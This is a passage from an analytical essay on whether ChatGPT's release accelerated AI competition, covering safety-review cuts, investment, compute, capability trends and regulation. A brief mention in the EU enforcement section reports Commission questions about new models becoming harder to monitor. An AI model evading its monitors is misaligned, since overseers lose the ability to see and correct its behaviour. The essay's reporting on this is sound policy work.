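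Staff cuts are weaker evidence. The Internet Patrol reported that Google's responsible AI team lost at least three people in January, including its head of governance and programs. But Google was cutting about 12,000 jobs across the company, and it might have made the same cuts to the team without ChatGPT.

The pressure at Microsoft began before ChatGPT's release. The newsletter Platformer reported in March 2023 that Microsoft had laid off its ethics and society team, which helped product designers apply the company's principles for responsible AI. Microsoft kept a separate office that wrote the rules. Platformer also obtained a recording of a meeting held after a reorganisation in October 2022, before ChatGPT was public, in which an executive told the team that Microsoft's leaders were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. The Wall Street Journal reported in June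 2023 that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against adding GPT-4 to Bing without further training.

These reports provide fairly strong evidence that Google weakened its review process because of ChatGPT, and weak evidence that Microsoft did. They contain little about Baidu, and they don't show that Anthropic shortened its tests or that the faster reviews injured anyone. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, called the competition "a race to the bottom" and worried that companies were releasing products before anyone fully understood how they behaved. The evidence supports her view that standards were falling, but nobody knows how far they fell.

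### The Georgetown study and Altman's objection

Anthropic's delay became the subject of a dispute inside OpenAI. In October 2023, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published *Decoding Intentions*, a study by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, who was then on OpenAI's board.

The study examines how governments and companies can make their intentions believable. Anyone can claim to care about safety, so the claim is more convincing if the speaker would lose something by going back on it. CSET calls such statements and actions "costly signals" and describes four kinds. A company can tie its hands with a public promise that it would be embarrassed to break. It can sink costs upfront, for example by building test facilities. It can accept "installment costs", which it keeps paying over time, or "reducible costs", which it pays upfront but may recover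 later.

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner thought the GPT-4 system card had informed researchers about the model's risks, but had been less successful as a signal of OpenAI's commitment to safety because the release of ChatGPT four months earlier overshadowed it. They wrote that ChatGPT had created urgency inside large technology companies, which then tried to speed up or bypass their safety and ethics reviews. Anthropic, by contrast, had held Claude back until another company released something similar. This meant giving up an early chance to win customers and attention, which the study treated as an installment cost. They thought Anthropic had shown its willingness to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT "appeared to spur".

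The study's example of a weakened review was Google's Green Lane, which the press had reported nine months before, so the study adds an interpretation of that evidence but no independent evidence. The comparison with Anthropic is also limited, because an outsider cannot tell how much of the delay in releasing Claude was restraint and how much was a young company's lack of computing power or staff. Even if it was all restraint, Claude was not entirely secret, since rumours of it had reportedly reached OpenAI before the launch of ChatGPT. A company that builds a powerful system can put some pressure on rivals without releasing it, although much less than a hit product does.

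The New York Times reported in November 2023 that Altman had complained to Toner about the paper. In an email to colleagues, he wrote that he had reprimanded her and that the paper was dangerous to OpenAI, particularly because the Federal Trade Commission, a US regulator, was investigating the company. He thought criticism from a board member carried a lot of weight. Toner defended the paper as an academic analysis of how hard it is for the public to understand what countries and companies intend.

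Altman's concern was reasonable, because companies do not expect directors to criticise them in print while a regulator is investigating. But he reportedly objected to the damage the study could do, not to its accuracy. He did not thereby rebut the claim that ChatGPT led rivals to cut corners, which OpenAI itself had treated as a serious possibility seven months earlier.

### OpenAI's own forecasts

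Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI consulted forecasters, who predicted that delaying the release by another six months and publicizing it more quietly would reduce acceleration risk. OpenAI judged their expertise by their record in forecasting competitions. It asked them to predict "concrete indicators" of acceleration but published neither the indicators nor the probabilities, so outsiders cannot check the forecasts against what rivals then did. OpenAI called its method experimental and said it was working on more reliable estimates.

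OpenAI also studied GPT-4's effect on international stability and concluded that the model would most likely affect other countries by raising demand there for competing products. It listed factors that could add to the acceleration, including governments' innovation policies, the informal exchange of know-how between scientists, and export controls. Ernie Bot, which Baidu unveiled two days after OpenAI published these findings, fits the pattern. But Baidu had confirmed in February that it was building a chatbot, so OpenAI may have been describing a reaction that had already begun.

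If OpenAI was right that quiet publicity has a limited effect when a new capability is easy to use, a developer that wants to avoid starting a race must limit who can use the system, because users will tell others about it.

This does not contradict the forecasters, who were asked about GPT-4. By March 2023 the public already had a free chatbot, and GPT-4 was a better model with a familiar interface, available at first to paying subscribers. Publicity may matter more when ease of use is not what makes a product newsworthy. OpenAI did publicize GPT-4's abilities. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) included scores on many exams, including a bar exam score at around the 90th percentile of human candidates, and journalists repeated them.

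It is unclear how much OpenAI's six months of safety work delayed GPT-4's launch, since OpenAI would have needed some of that time to finish the product anyway. Microsoft had also shortened the wait by running Bing's chatbot on a version of GPT-4 since February, which it confirmed on the day GPT-4 came out. A further six-month delay would have required Microsoft to withdraw a product while it was competing with Google, which may partly explain why OpenAI did not wait longer.

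Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August 2026, after OpenAI paused some of its training, Toner wrote that "pacing the frontier" means companies giving themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, by choice or because they have to. She was arguing against treating restraint as a fixed delay. By that standard, the value of six more months for GPT-4 would have depended on whether OpenAI had anything left to test and whether rivals used the time to test their own chatbots properly.

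### Whether another company would soon have done the same

ChatGPT's defenders can reply that a race was coming anyway. Google already had LaMDA, and Anthropic had Claude. Meta had released Galactica, a language model trained on scientific papers, on 15 November 2022, but withdrew the public demonstration three days later because it produced convincing but false science. Image generators had already shown that ordinary people would use generative AI. According to Grant and Metz, more than 3 million people had used OpenAI's DALL-E. Microsoft had been testing chatbots in Bing on a small scale since 2020.

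Pichai supported this view in October 2025. He credited OpenAI with going first, but said that "in a different world" Google would probably have launched its chatbot "a few months down the line", according to NDTV. He added that the chatbot still had many problems and that people would not have accepted it from Google in that state.

Pichai knows more about Google's plans than almost anyone, but he was speaking three years later and had an interest in showing that Google had not been far behind. The plans reported at the time suggest that Google was moving more slowly. Less than two weeks after ChatGPT's launch, Google executives reviewed the products they expected to present in May 2023. The list included a third version of AI Test Kitchen, the app in which Google let people try its prototypes. Google had owned LaMDA for a year and a half but had given the public only limited access to it.

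The speed of rivals' responses to ChatGPT can be misleading, because copying a success is easier than deciding to attempt it. Quartz concluded that companies could match one another's breakthroughs within months, recalling a leaked memo of May 2023 in which a Google researcher argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a lasting advantage. Google opened Bard 111 days after ChatGPT's launch because it had moved staff from other work and had seen what the public wanted. It would probably have taken longer without ChatGPT as an example. OpenAI's API customers had been able to build a chatbot on GPT-3.5 models since the spring of 2022, and none had produced anything as popular.

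How much earlier the race began depends on what one imagines OpenAI doing instead. The table gives rough estimates for three cases.

| If OpenAI had not released ChatGPT | Delay to the race | Reason for the estimate | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Microsoft still launch GPT-4 and the Bing chatbot | 2 to 6 months | GPT-4 had finished its main training in August 2022 | Microsoft may have hurried Bing because of ChatGPT |
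| OpenAI and Microsoft hold back, and Google acts as Pichai recalls | 3 to 9 months | Google had a chatbot in development | Pichai's account is a recollection |
| OpenAI and Microsoft hold back, and Google keeps to its cautious habits | 1 to 2 years | Google had kept LaMDA from the wider public | Another company might have moved first |

The case with the shortest delay is the weakest defence of OpenAI, because OpenAI and its main partner would still have started the race. A defender who claims that someone else would have done the same has to rely on the other two cases. Across those two, the best guess seems to be a delay of about six months to a year, though a few months or two years would not be surprising.

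A delay of that size would have made little difference to preparedness in the simple model above. But the model leaves out the standards that companies adopt once they are racing, which could have turned out differently. If the race had begun with a cautious Google launch, Google's ethics reviewers might have kept more authority. It might also have begun with another launch like Galactica's, and a worse scandal. Anthropic held back a working chatbot only until a competitor had released something similar. Its restraint could therefore slow the race only while every other company with a good chatbot was also holding back.

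## Investment and new developers after ChatGPT

Rivals that already had chatbots could respond to ChatGPT within months. Investors and new companies took longer to affect AI development, but they changed the number of competing developers and how much computing power those developers could buy. Premise 6 of OpenAI's argument, that release does not speed up dangerous AI development enough to outweigh its benefits, depends partly on how much of this change ChatGPT caused.

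### Private investment

The annual AI Index from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI) uses data from the research company Quid to report how much money venture capital funds and other private investors put into AI companies. According to Our World in Data's *External funding for privately held generative AI companies* (2026), these figures leave out listed companies such as Google, and any company's own spending on research and data centres. They therefore understate total spending on AI.

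The table's totals for all AI come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The generative AI figures for 2022 to 2024 come from Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), with those for 2022 and 2023 calculated from that report's growth rates.

| Year | All private AI investment ($ billion) | Generative AI ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 145.4 | – |
| 2022 | 113.0 | Less than 4 |
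| 2023 | 104.3 | 28.6 |
| 2024 | 151.5 | 33.9 |
| 2025 | 344.7 | 170.9 (2026 edition) |

The last generative AI figure is not strictly comparable with the others, because Quid keeps adding companies and revising earlier years. Stanford HAI reported in 2026 that generative AI investment grew by "more than 200%" in 2025. Growth from $33.9 billion to $170.9 billion would be about 400%, so Quid had probably raised its 2024 figure to between $43 billion and $57 billion.

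Total private investment in AI fell in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's launch. Generative AI's share rose from about 3% to 27%, while investment in the rest of AI fell by roughly $33 billion. ChatGPT seems at first to have redirected money within AI more than it attracted new money. Total investment did not pass its 2021 peak until 2024 and did not boom until 2025.

A few deals account for much of the growth. New Electronics' *Funding for generative AI surges* (2024) lists Microsoft's $10 billion deal with OpenAI among the largest investments of 2023. If Quid counted the deal in full, it made up about a third of generative AI investment that year. OpenAI's $40 billion funding round of March 2025 equals almost a quarter of the 2025 total. American companies received 96% of the 2025 total.

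### Spending on data centres

The largest technology companies spend more on equipment and buildings than private investors put into AI companies. The table shows the combined capital spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. The figures up to 2024 are rounded from the companies' accounts. Those for 2025 and 2026 are based on a count that Tom's Hardware reported after the first quarter of 2026, when the four companies planned to spend 77% more than the year before.

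| Year | Capital spending of the four companies ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| 2021 | About 130 |
| 2022 | About 155 |
| 2023 | About 150 |
| 2024 | About 245 |
| 2025 | About 410 |
| 2026 (planned) | About 725 |

These sums include spending on Amazon's warehouses and other things unrelated to AI. Amazon cut its warehouse spending in 2023, so the totals understate that year's growth in data-centre spending. Sales of AI chips rose sooner. Nvidia, the main supplier, increased its data-centre revenue by 41% in the financial year that ended in January 2023, and by 217% in the next one.

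### OpenAI and Anthropic

Microsoft announced a new investment in OpenAI on 23 January 2023, less than eight weeks after ChatGPT's launch. It did not publish the amount, which press reports put at $10 billion. Microsoft had already invested $1 billion in 2019, and negotiations for the new investment began before ChatGPT's launch. The Wall Street Journal reported in October 2022 that the two companies were in advanced talks. ChatGPT may have improved OpenAI's terms.

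Anthropic also had money before ChatGPT. It raised $124 million in 2021 and $580 million in April 2022. Most of the 2022 money came from Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed that November. Anthropic raised far more after ChatGPT's release. Amazon promised it up to $4 billion in September 2023, and in September 2025 it raised $13 billion in a single round, 22 times as much as in April 2022. Anthropic would have existed without ChatGPT, but it might well have stayed a much smaller company.

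Much of this money pays for computing. OpenAI's reported spending on computing rose from about $0.4 billion in 2022 to $16.3 billion in 2025, according to figures from the research organisation Epoch AI, reproduced by Stanford HAI.

### New frontier developers

Investors funded 31 new generative AI companies in 2019, 179 in 2023, 214 in 2024 and 311 in 2025. Very few of them try to build frontier models. The table lists six that do or have said they will. Its scores, taken from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, are on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many benchmarks into one scale. GPT-3.5 scores 118.6 on the index and the first GPT-4 scores 125.8.

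| Developer | Founded | Founders' stated aim | First notable model | Score (best model then available) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI (US) | March 2023 | To understand the universe | Grok 4, July 2025 | 147.4 (148.8) |
| Moonshot AI (China) | March 2023 | To build AGI | Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025 | 145.1 (150.3) |
| Mistral (France) | April 2023 | To publish open models and give Europe its own developer | Mixtral 8x7B, December 2023 | 118.2 (125.8) |
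| DeepSeek (China) | July 2023 | To do basic research on AGI | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 139.3 (142.3) |
| Safe Superintelligence (US) | June 2024 | To build safe superintelligence and nothing else | None planned before then | – |
| Thinking Machines (US) | February 2025 | To make AI easier to understand and customise | None at first; it began with a service for fine-tuning other developers' models | – |

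Mixtral only matched GPT-3.5, so Mistral was about a year behind when it became well known. xAI, Moonshot and DeepSeek each came within about five points of the best model, a smaller gap than the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

Of the six, DeepSeek is the most likely to have existed without ChatGPT. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, ran a hedge fund called High-Flyer that had bought about 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips by 2021, and he described his motive as curiosity about intelligence. High-Flyer could fund the research itself, so DeepSeek didn't need outside investors. But High-Flyer turned to large language models only in the spring of 2023, and might have done so later if ChatGPT had not shown what they could do. Other Chinese developers, including Zhipu and MiniMax, were founded before ChatGPT's release.

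Mistral raised €105 million within weeks of its founding, before it had a product, which would have been very hard a year earlier. Its founders had worked on language models at DeepMind and Meta, and might have started a company at some point anyway.

xAI is closest to what critics of OpenAI feared. Elon Musk had a personal quarrel with OpenAI and complained that ChatGPT was too "politically correct". In July 2023 he said he would pause the development of advanced AI if he could, but thought this unrealistic, and so would build it himself. Musk might have started an AI company without ChatGPT, since he had worried about Google's lead in AI for years. Still, his reasoning is an example of acceleration risk, in that he cited other people's progress as a reason to add to it. Two years later, xAI trained Grok 4 with roughly 24 times as much computing as GPT-4, on Epoch's estimates.

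Of the new developers, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines benefited most from ChatGPT, because investors were paying largely for their founders' reputations, which ChatGPT had made. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence after voting to dismiss Altman and then regretting it. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines, which raised $2 billion in its first major round at a valuation of $12 billion. Sutskever originally planned to release nothing until his company had built superintelligence, the opposite of iterative deployment. But in November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he now placed more importance on deploying AI incrementally. OpenAI's defenders can fairly cite this in support of iterative deployment, since Sutskever had good reason to distinguish his company from OpenAI.

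### How much ChatGPT caused

Investment in AI had been falling before ChatGPT's launch. Computing's *AI investment falls for first time in a decade* (2023) reported that it fell 26.7% in 2022, to $91.9 billion by the figures available then, with larger falls in the United States and China. Interest rates were rising and technology shares had dropped. Investment would probably have recovered somewhat even without ChatGPT, so comparing 2022 with 2025 exaggerates its effect.

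A better comparison is between generative AI and other AI in 2023, because interest rates affected both. Generative AI investment increased more than sevenfold that year, while investment in other AI fell by about 30%. Generative AI's earlier growth does not explain the 2023 increase either. Our World in Data reported that generative AI funding in 2023 was nearly nine times the 2022 amount and about 25 times the 2019 amount, so it had less than tripled from 2019 to 2022. At that rate, it would have reached about $6 billion in 2023 instead of $28.6 billion.

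Other developments in generative AI also attracted investors around the time of ChatGPT's release. Image generators had already excited them, and in October 2022 Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, and Jasper, which sold a writing tool based on OpenAI's models, each raised more than $100 million. GPT-4, released in March 2023, would have impressed investors even without ChatGPT.

Evidence from the weeks after the launch helps separate these causes. The economists Andrea Eisfeldt, Gregor Schubert and Miao Ben Zhang estimated how much of each American company's work generative AI could do. They found that, after ChatGPT's release, shares in the most exposed companies earned about 0.4 percentage points more per day than shares in the least exposed. This shows that investors changed their expectations before GPT-4 came out. The finding is weaker evidence about AI developers, because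 the most exposed companies were mostly potential users of AI, and other news can affect a whole group of companies at once.

Chip buyers reacted early too. In February 2023 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors that activity around AI infrastructure had "gone through the roof in the last 60 days". Huang had a commercial interest in saying so, but Nvidia's later revenue supported his claim. Interest also spread well beyond technology companies. Nearly 80% of earnings calls at the 500 largest American companies mentioned AI in 2023, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside New AI Index*.

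ChatGPT probably caused most of the surge in generative AI funding in 2023. The case that it caused the 2025 boom is much weaker, because by then investors could judge better models and actual sales. By early 2026, OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $25 billion and Anthropic's was $19 billion. Without ChatGPT, some other product would probably have revealed the demand for generative AI eventually.

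ChatGPT probably brought the race forward by six months to a year, judging by rivals' plans. If so, it also brought the investment forward. Generative AI investment at least tripled in 2025, so if the same boom had started a year later, the 2025 total would have been at most a third of what it was. Investment would then have reached the actual 2025 level in 2026. On this account, ChatGPT affected the timing of the investment much more than whether it happened.

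### Whether AI progress sped up

More money and more developers do not necessarily mean faster progress. Epoch AI tested whether progress had sped up by fitting two connected straight lines to the best score on its index at each date from December 2021 to December 2025. In the best fit, the lines met at 8 April 2024. The best score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it. Epoch describes this as a 90% acceleration, though the fitted slopes give 85%.

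These estimates are quite uncertain because only 17 models set a new record in the period. Epoch's 90% interval runs from 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up and from March 2023 to August 2024 for the date of the break. The two lines fitted better than a single straight line in at least 80% of resampled datasets. Epoch did not compare the two lines with a smooth exponential curve, so progress may have sped up gradually instead of at a particular moment.

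The essay *General capability* raises a more basic objection. The size of a point on the index depends on modelling assumptions, as it does for IQ, so a gain from 120 to 130 need not equal a gain from 140 to 150. This weakens any claim that AI improved "twice as fast". However, a separate measure also suggests that progress accelerated. METR measures the length of tasks by how long they take skilled people, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time. *METR time horizons now 10x year* calculates that this length has been growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. Epoch found a smaller acceleration, of 40%, in METR's earlier figures.

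The timing does not fit a simple account in which ChatGPT attracted investment and that investment sped up progress. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, and the best model of early April 2024 scored 127.3, so the record rose by only 1.5 points in the year when ChatGPT's success had its greatest effect on funding. It then rose by 15 points before the end of 2024. Some delay is to be expected, since companies need time to build data centres and train models. The four large technology companies did not greatly increase their spending until 2024, but that was not the only change that year.

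In September 2024 OpenAI released the first of its reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Developers train them with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. Since that release, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without this training, according to Epoch AI. Its further analysis, *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, found an acceleration in three of four measures. Separate trends for reasoning models and other models fit those three measures best, with reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast.

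If money alone had sped up progress, ordinary models should also have improved faster, but they did not. This is good evidence that the new method was important, but it isn't conclusive. Developers moved their best researchers and much of their computing power to reasoning models, which may be part of the reason ordinary models improved slowly.

Epoch estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a fifth as much computing as OpenAI used for GPT-4, although the estimate for GPT-4 is rough and the true share could be anywhere from a tenth to a half. R1 nevertheless scored 13.5 points higher than GPT-4. DeepSeek could not have done this in 2022 with the same amount of computing, because it relied on methods developed over the following two years, some of which other developers had published. Those developers had often paid for their experiments with money from the boom that followed ChatGPT.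 The boom therefore probably contributed to the acceleration through research as well as through larger models, but nobody has measured how much it contributed.

Another possible cause is AI itself, as developers use their models to write code and run experiments. Globaia reports that METR, in an assessment of Anthropic published in November 2026, estimated that progress at the company had about doubled. METR also thought the public had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. Not all of these causes should count against OpenAI's release policy. For society to break even, adaptation would have had to become 1.85 times as fast if release had caused the whole 85% increase, but only about 1.17 times as fast if it had caused a fifth of it.

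### The compute overhang after ChatGPT

Altman's preference for short timelines assumed that building AI early would reduce the compute overhang and so make later progress more gradual. This works if the supply of chips grows at much the same rate whatever AI developers do, but ChatGPT's success showed that the rate depends on what they do. Nvidia's data-centre revenue had been growing by about 40% a year, then tripled. Part of that increase reflected higher prices, but manufacturers also made many more chips.

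OpenAI set out to increase the supply of computing further. In February 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was talking to investors, including the government of the United Arab Emirates, about a plan to expand chip production that could need $5 trillion to $7 trillion. Altman later disputed the figure, and no project of that size followed. But in January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, which was to spend between $100 billion and $500 billion on American data centres by 2029, and that September OpenAI agreed to buy $300 billion of computing from Oracle over five years. Critics of Altman's chip plans pointed out that a company worried mainly about an overhang would have had little reason to increase the supply.

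Whether the overhang grew depends on how one measures it. Suppose, for illustration, that the world has 100 units of suitable computing power and the largest training run uses 10. A developer that suddenly used the whole supply could train at ten times that scale. Now suppose a popular release increases the supply to 400 units and leads developers to use 200 of them for their largest run. A sudden increase could then be at most twofold, so by this measure the release has reduced the overhang. But the total supply has grown, so someone who then discovers a training method ten times as efficient can apply it to 400 units instead of 100.

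Reasoning models were nearly an example of this. Reinforcement learning used only a small part of developers' computing power at first, so they could expand it quickly on chips they already had. Epoch estimated that o3, OpenAI's reasoning model of April 2025, used about 10% as much computing power for reinforcement learning as for its initial training. Three months later, xAI suggested that it had used equal amounts for the two stages of training Grok 4, though Epoch thought the reinforcement learning share might be lower. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicts that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable part of spending and developers can no longer expand it so cheaply. Years of early deployment had not prevented this burst of progress, and the data centres built after ChatGPT probably made it larger.

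The best defence of Altman's reasoning is that waiting could have been worse. Chips were improving before 2022 because people also wanted them for games, scientific computing and cloud services. Some organisations outside the main AI companies already owned enough hardware to begin building models, including High-Flyer, which had 10,000 chips. If nobody had built large language models until 2030, developers might then have gone from something like GPT-3 to something like GPT-6 in a year or two. Instead, developers released dozens of models of intermediate ability, and outsiders could study many of them.

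This argument is strong against secrecy until 2030, which few of OpenAI's critics wanted, but much weaker against a delay of about a year. At the growth rate before ChatGPT, a year's delay would have added roughly 40% to annual spending on data-centre chips, a modest overhang. The boom added about five times as much in the same period. The original reasoning holds only if the benefit of having more systems to learn from along the way outweighs the extra computing power now available to whoever makes the next breakthrough.

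## How governments and lawmakers responded

Altman argued in February 2023 that a gradual transition to more powerful AI would give policymakers time to put regulation in place. Lawmaking is a fairly good test of this part of the adaptation claim because each step has a date. The table gives the number of months from ChatGPT's launch to each step, rounded to the nearest month. Enforcement here includes any formal use of the rules, even a request for information.

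| Measure | Proposal | Adoption | First duty | First enforcement | Systems the drafters had in mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's block of ChatGPT | – | – | – | 4 | None (a 2018 privacy law) |
| China's generative AI rules | 4 | 7 | 8 | 9 | Public chatbots and image generators |
| US executive order | – | 11 | 14 | None known before its repeal | Models larger than GPT-4 |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | 6 | 18 | 32 | 45 | Models like GPT-4 |
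| EU rules for high-risk uses | 19 months before launch | 18 | 60 (planned) | – | Software for one purpose, such as screening job applicants |
| California's SB 53 | 25 | 34 | 37 | None known | Frontier models of 2025 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 27 | 37 | 49 | – | Frontier models of 2025 |
| FRONTIER Act (US Congress) | 44 | – | – | – | Frontier models of 2026 |

Authorities that already had suitable powers, or could issue rules without a legislature, acted within a year of ChatGPT's release. Laws imposing duties on frontier developers took about three years to have any effect.

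### Italy and China

Italy was the first Western country to block ChatGPT, and it could act quickly because it needed no new law. On 30 March 2023 its data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to limit its processing of Italian users' data (Liguori and Foco, 2023). The Garante was applying the General Data Protection Regulation, an EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018, the month before OpenAI published its first GPT model. Ten days before the order, the Garante had received a report of a breach affecting users' conversations and subscribers' payment information, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*. It also objected that OpenAI collected data unlawfully and did not check users' ages.

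OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in Italy and restored it on 28 April 2023. By then it had made most of the changes the Garante wanted, on age checks, transparency and people's rights over their data, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT is back in Italy* (2023). The Garante continued its inquiry and in December 2024 announced a €15 million fine, which OpenAI said it would appeal.

This is a good example of a regulator correcting a product in use. But the faults concerned personal data, for which Europe already had rules and experienced inspectors. No authority had similar powers over dangers such as hacking or a loss of control over AI.

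China wrote new rules almost as quickly. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, published a draft on 11 April 2023. It and six other agencies issued the final *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) on 10 July, effective 15 August. Guarini Global calls them China's first binding regulation on generative AI. The draft required everything a model generated to be true and accurate. The final version requires only effective measures to improve accuracy, and exempts systems that developers do not offer to the public. Chatbots open to the public needed official clearance, and Baidu and several competitors launched theirs at the end of August after receiving it.

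The Chinese agencies could issue binding rules without a legislative vote, and they had recent experience from completing rules on deepfakes just before ChatGPT's launch. Many of the 2023 rules concern censorship more than safety. China also fits the adaptation claim poorly, because officials were responding to a product that most of the public there had only heard about, and to chatbots that domestic companies were hurrying to build.

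### Bletchley, the safety institutes and the US order

In November 2023 the British government held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. The declaration created no duties. The summit's more lasting result was a new kind of public body, the AI safety institute, which employs technical staff to test models. Britain had announced a £100 million taskforce in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's launch, and at the summit it turned the taskforce into the first such institute. The United States announced its own the same week. A year later the two institutes published the results of their first joint test of a new model, a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they had tested before its release.

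These institutes are probably the clearest case of governments using the time to prepare, since few officials could have tested a frontier model in 2022. However, they depend on developers for access and on governments for support. The British institute was still testing new models in 2026, including GPT-6 Astra. The American one had by then been renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, an essay by a former White House staffer, senior officials dismissed its new head within days, and its staff reportedly spent much of the spring under a stop-work order.

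President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 was unusual because it set rules for AI systems larger than those of its time. It required developers to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and to share the results of their safety tests. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 had used about a fifth of that amount, and that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, used about five times the threshold. The requirement no longer applied by then, because President Trump had repealed the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Executive orders don't need a vote in Congress, so a president can issue them quickly and the next president can easily cancel them.

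The Trump administration took up advance testing in June 2026, when Trump asked frontier developers to voluntarily submit their models for government review up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). That month the administration also imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw two models from the public, and asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. The administration lifted the export controls at the end of June. The Hyperdimensional essay called the result a de facto licensing system whose requirements nobody knew, including the administration.

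The US government's strongest intervention followed Claude Mythos Preview, a model the public had never used. The essay calls this period the "post-Mythos" crisis. A system card and the experience of about 50 organisations were enough to alarm officials. They may have taken the warning seriously because chatbots had already accustomed them to the idea of powerful AI, but the episode weakens the claim that governments respond only to systems that everyone can try.

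### How ChatGPT changed the EU AI Act

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal would regulate AI according to its use, with strict duties for software that screens job applicants, for example, and none for a spam filter. This approach did not suit a general-purpose model, which customers could build into either kind of software. Uuk (2026) recounts in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* that the Future of Life Institute, where he works, and others pointed out this problem in August 2021. Slovenia and then France raised it while they chaired the Council, which represents national governments.

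The Council agreed its position on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's launch, so the chatbot can hardly have shaped it. The Council wanted to apply some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems, but left the Commission to settle the difficult questions later. *Byte by byte* (2023), by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reports that this followed an intense push by large technology companies to make the businesses using their models carry the responsibility.

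ChatGPT had a much clearer effect on the European Parliament. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023), Parliament added an article on "foundation models", a term new to the text, in June 2023, with duties that applied regardless of risk category. Uuk argues that the gap was already known and that ChatGPT made it "politically impossible to ignore". He helped shape these provisions and has reason to defend them, but the timing supports his account. Specialists had been making the same point for more than a year, and Parliament acted on it within seven months of ChatGPT's launch.

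The new duties were nearly dropped in November 2023, when France, Germany and Italy agreed to support "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models instead, according to GZERO Media's *EU AI regulation efforts hit a snag*. Fortune (2023) reported that France and Germany had worried that heavy rules would harm European developers such as Mistral and Aleph Alpha. In December negotiators nevertheless kept binding rules, in two tiers. All providers of general-purpose models must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, and most must also document how the model works. If a model poses "systemic risk", its provider must also test it against attack, assess and reduce the dangers, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The Act presumes such a risk when training takes more than 10^25 operations, about half of what Epoch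 estimates GPT-4 used.

The EU adopted the AI Act in May 2024. The duties for general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff at the time, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

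The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some concerned safety and security, and reportedly went to developers of some of the world's most advanced models. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November how many safety incidents they had had, where these had affected the EU and what they had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

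The rules for high-risk uses, the core of the 2021 proposal, have taken even longer. The EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports. If these dates hold, the first of these rules will apply five years after ChatGPT's launch and more than six and a half years after the proposal.

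The same amendments show that legislators can move faster when a harm is visible and easy to define. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into X after manipulated sexual images made with its Grok chatbot spread on the platform. From 2 December 2026, the EU bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Public release helped lawmakers see this problem, but only after people had been harmed.

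### State laws and the contest over federal ones

California made the first serious attempt to regulate frontier developers in the United States. SB 1047, introduced in February 2024, would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and be able to shut a model down. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that it focused on the largest models without considering how people used them. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder law that requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and safety information when they release a model, and to report serious incidents to the state. It took effect in January 2026.

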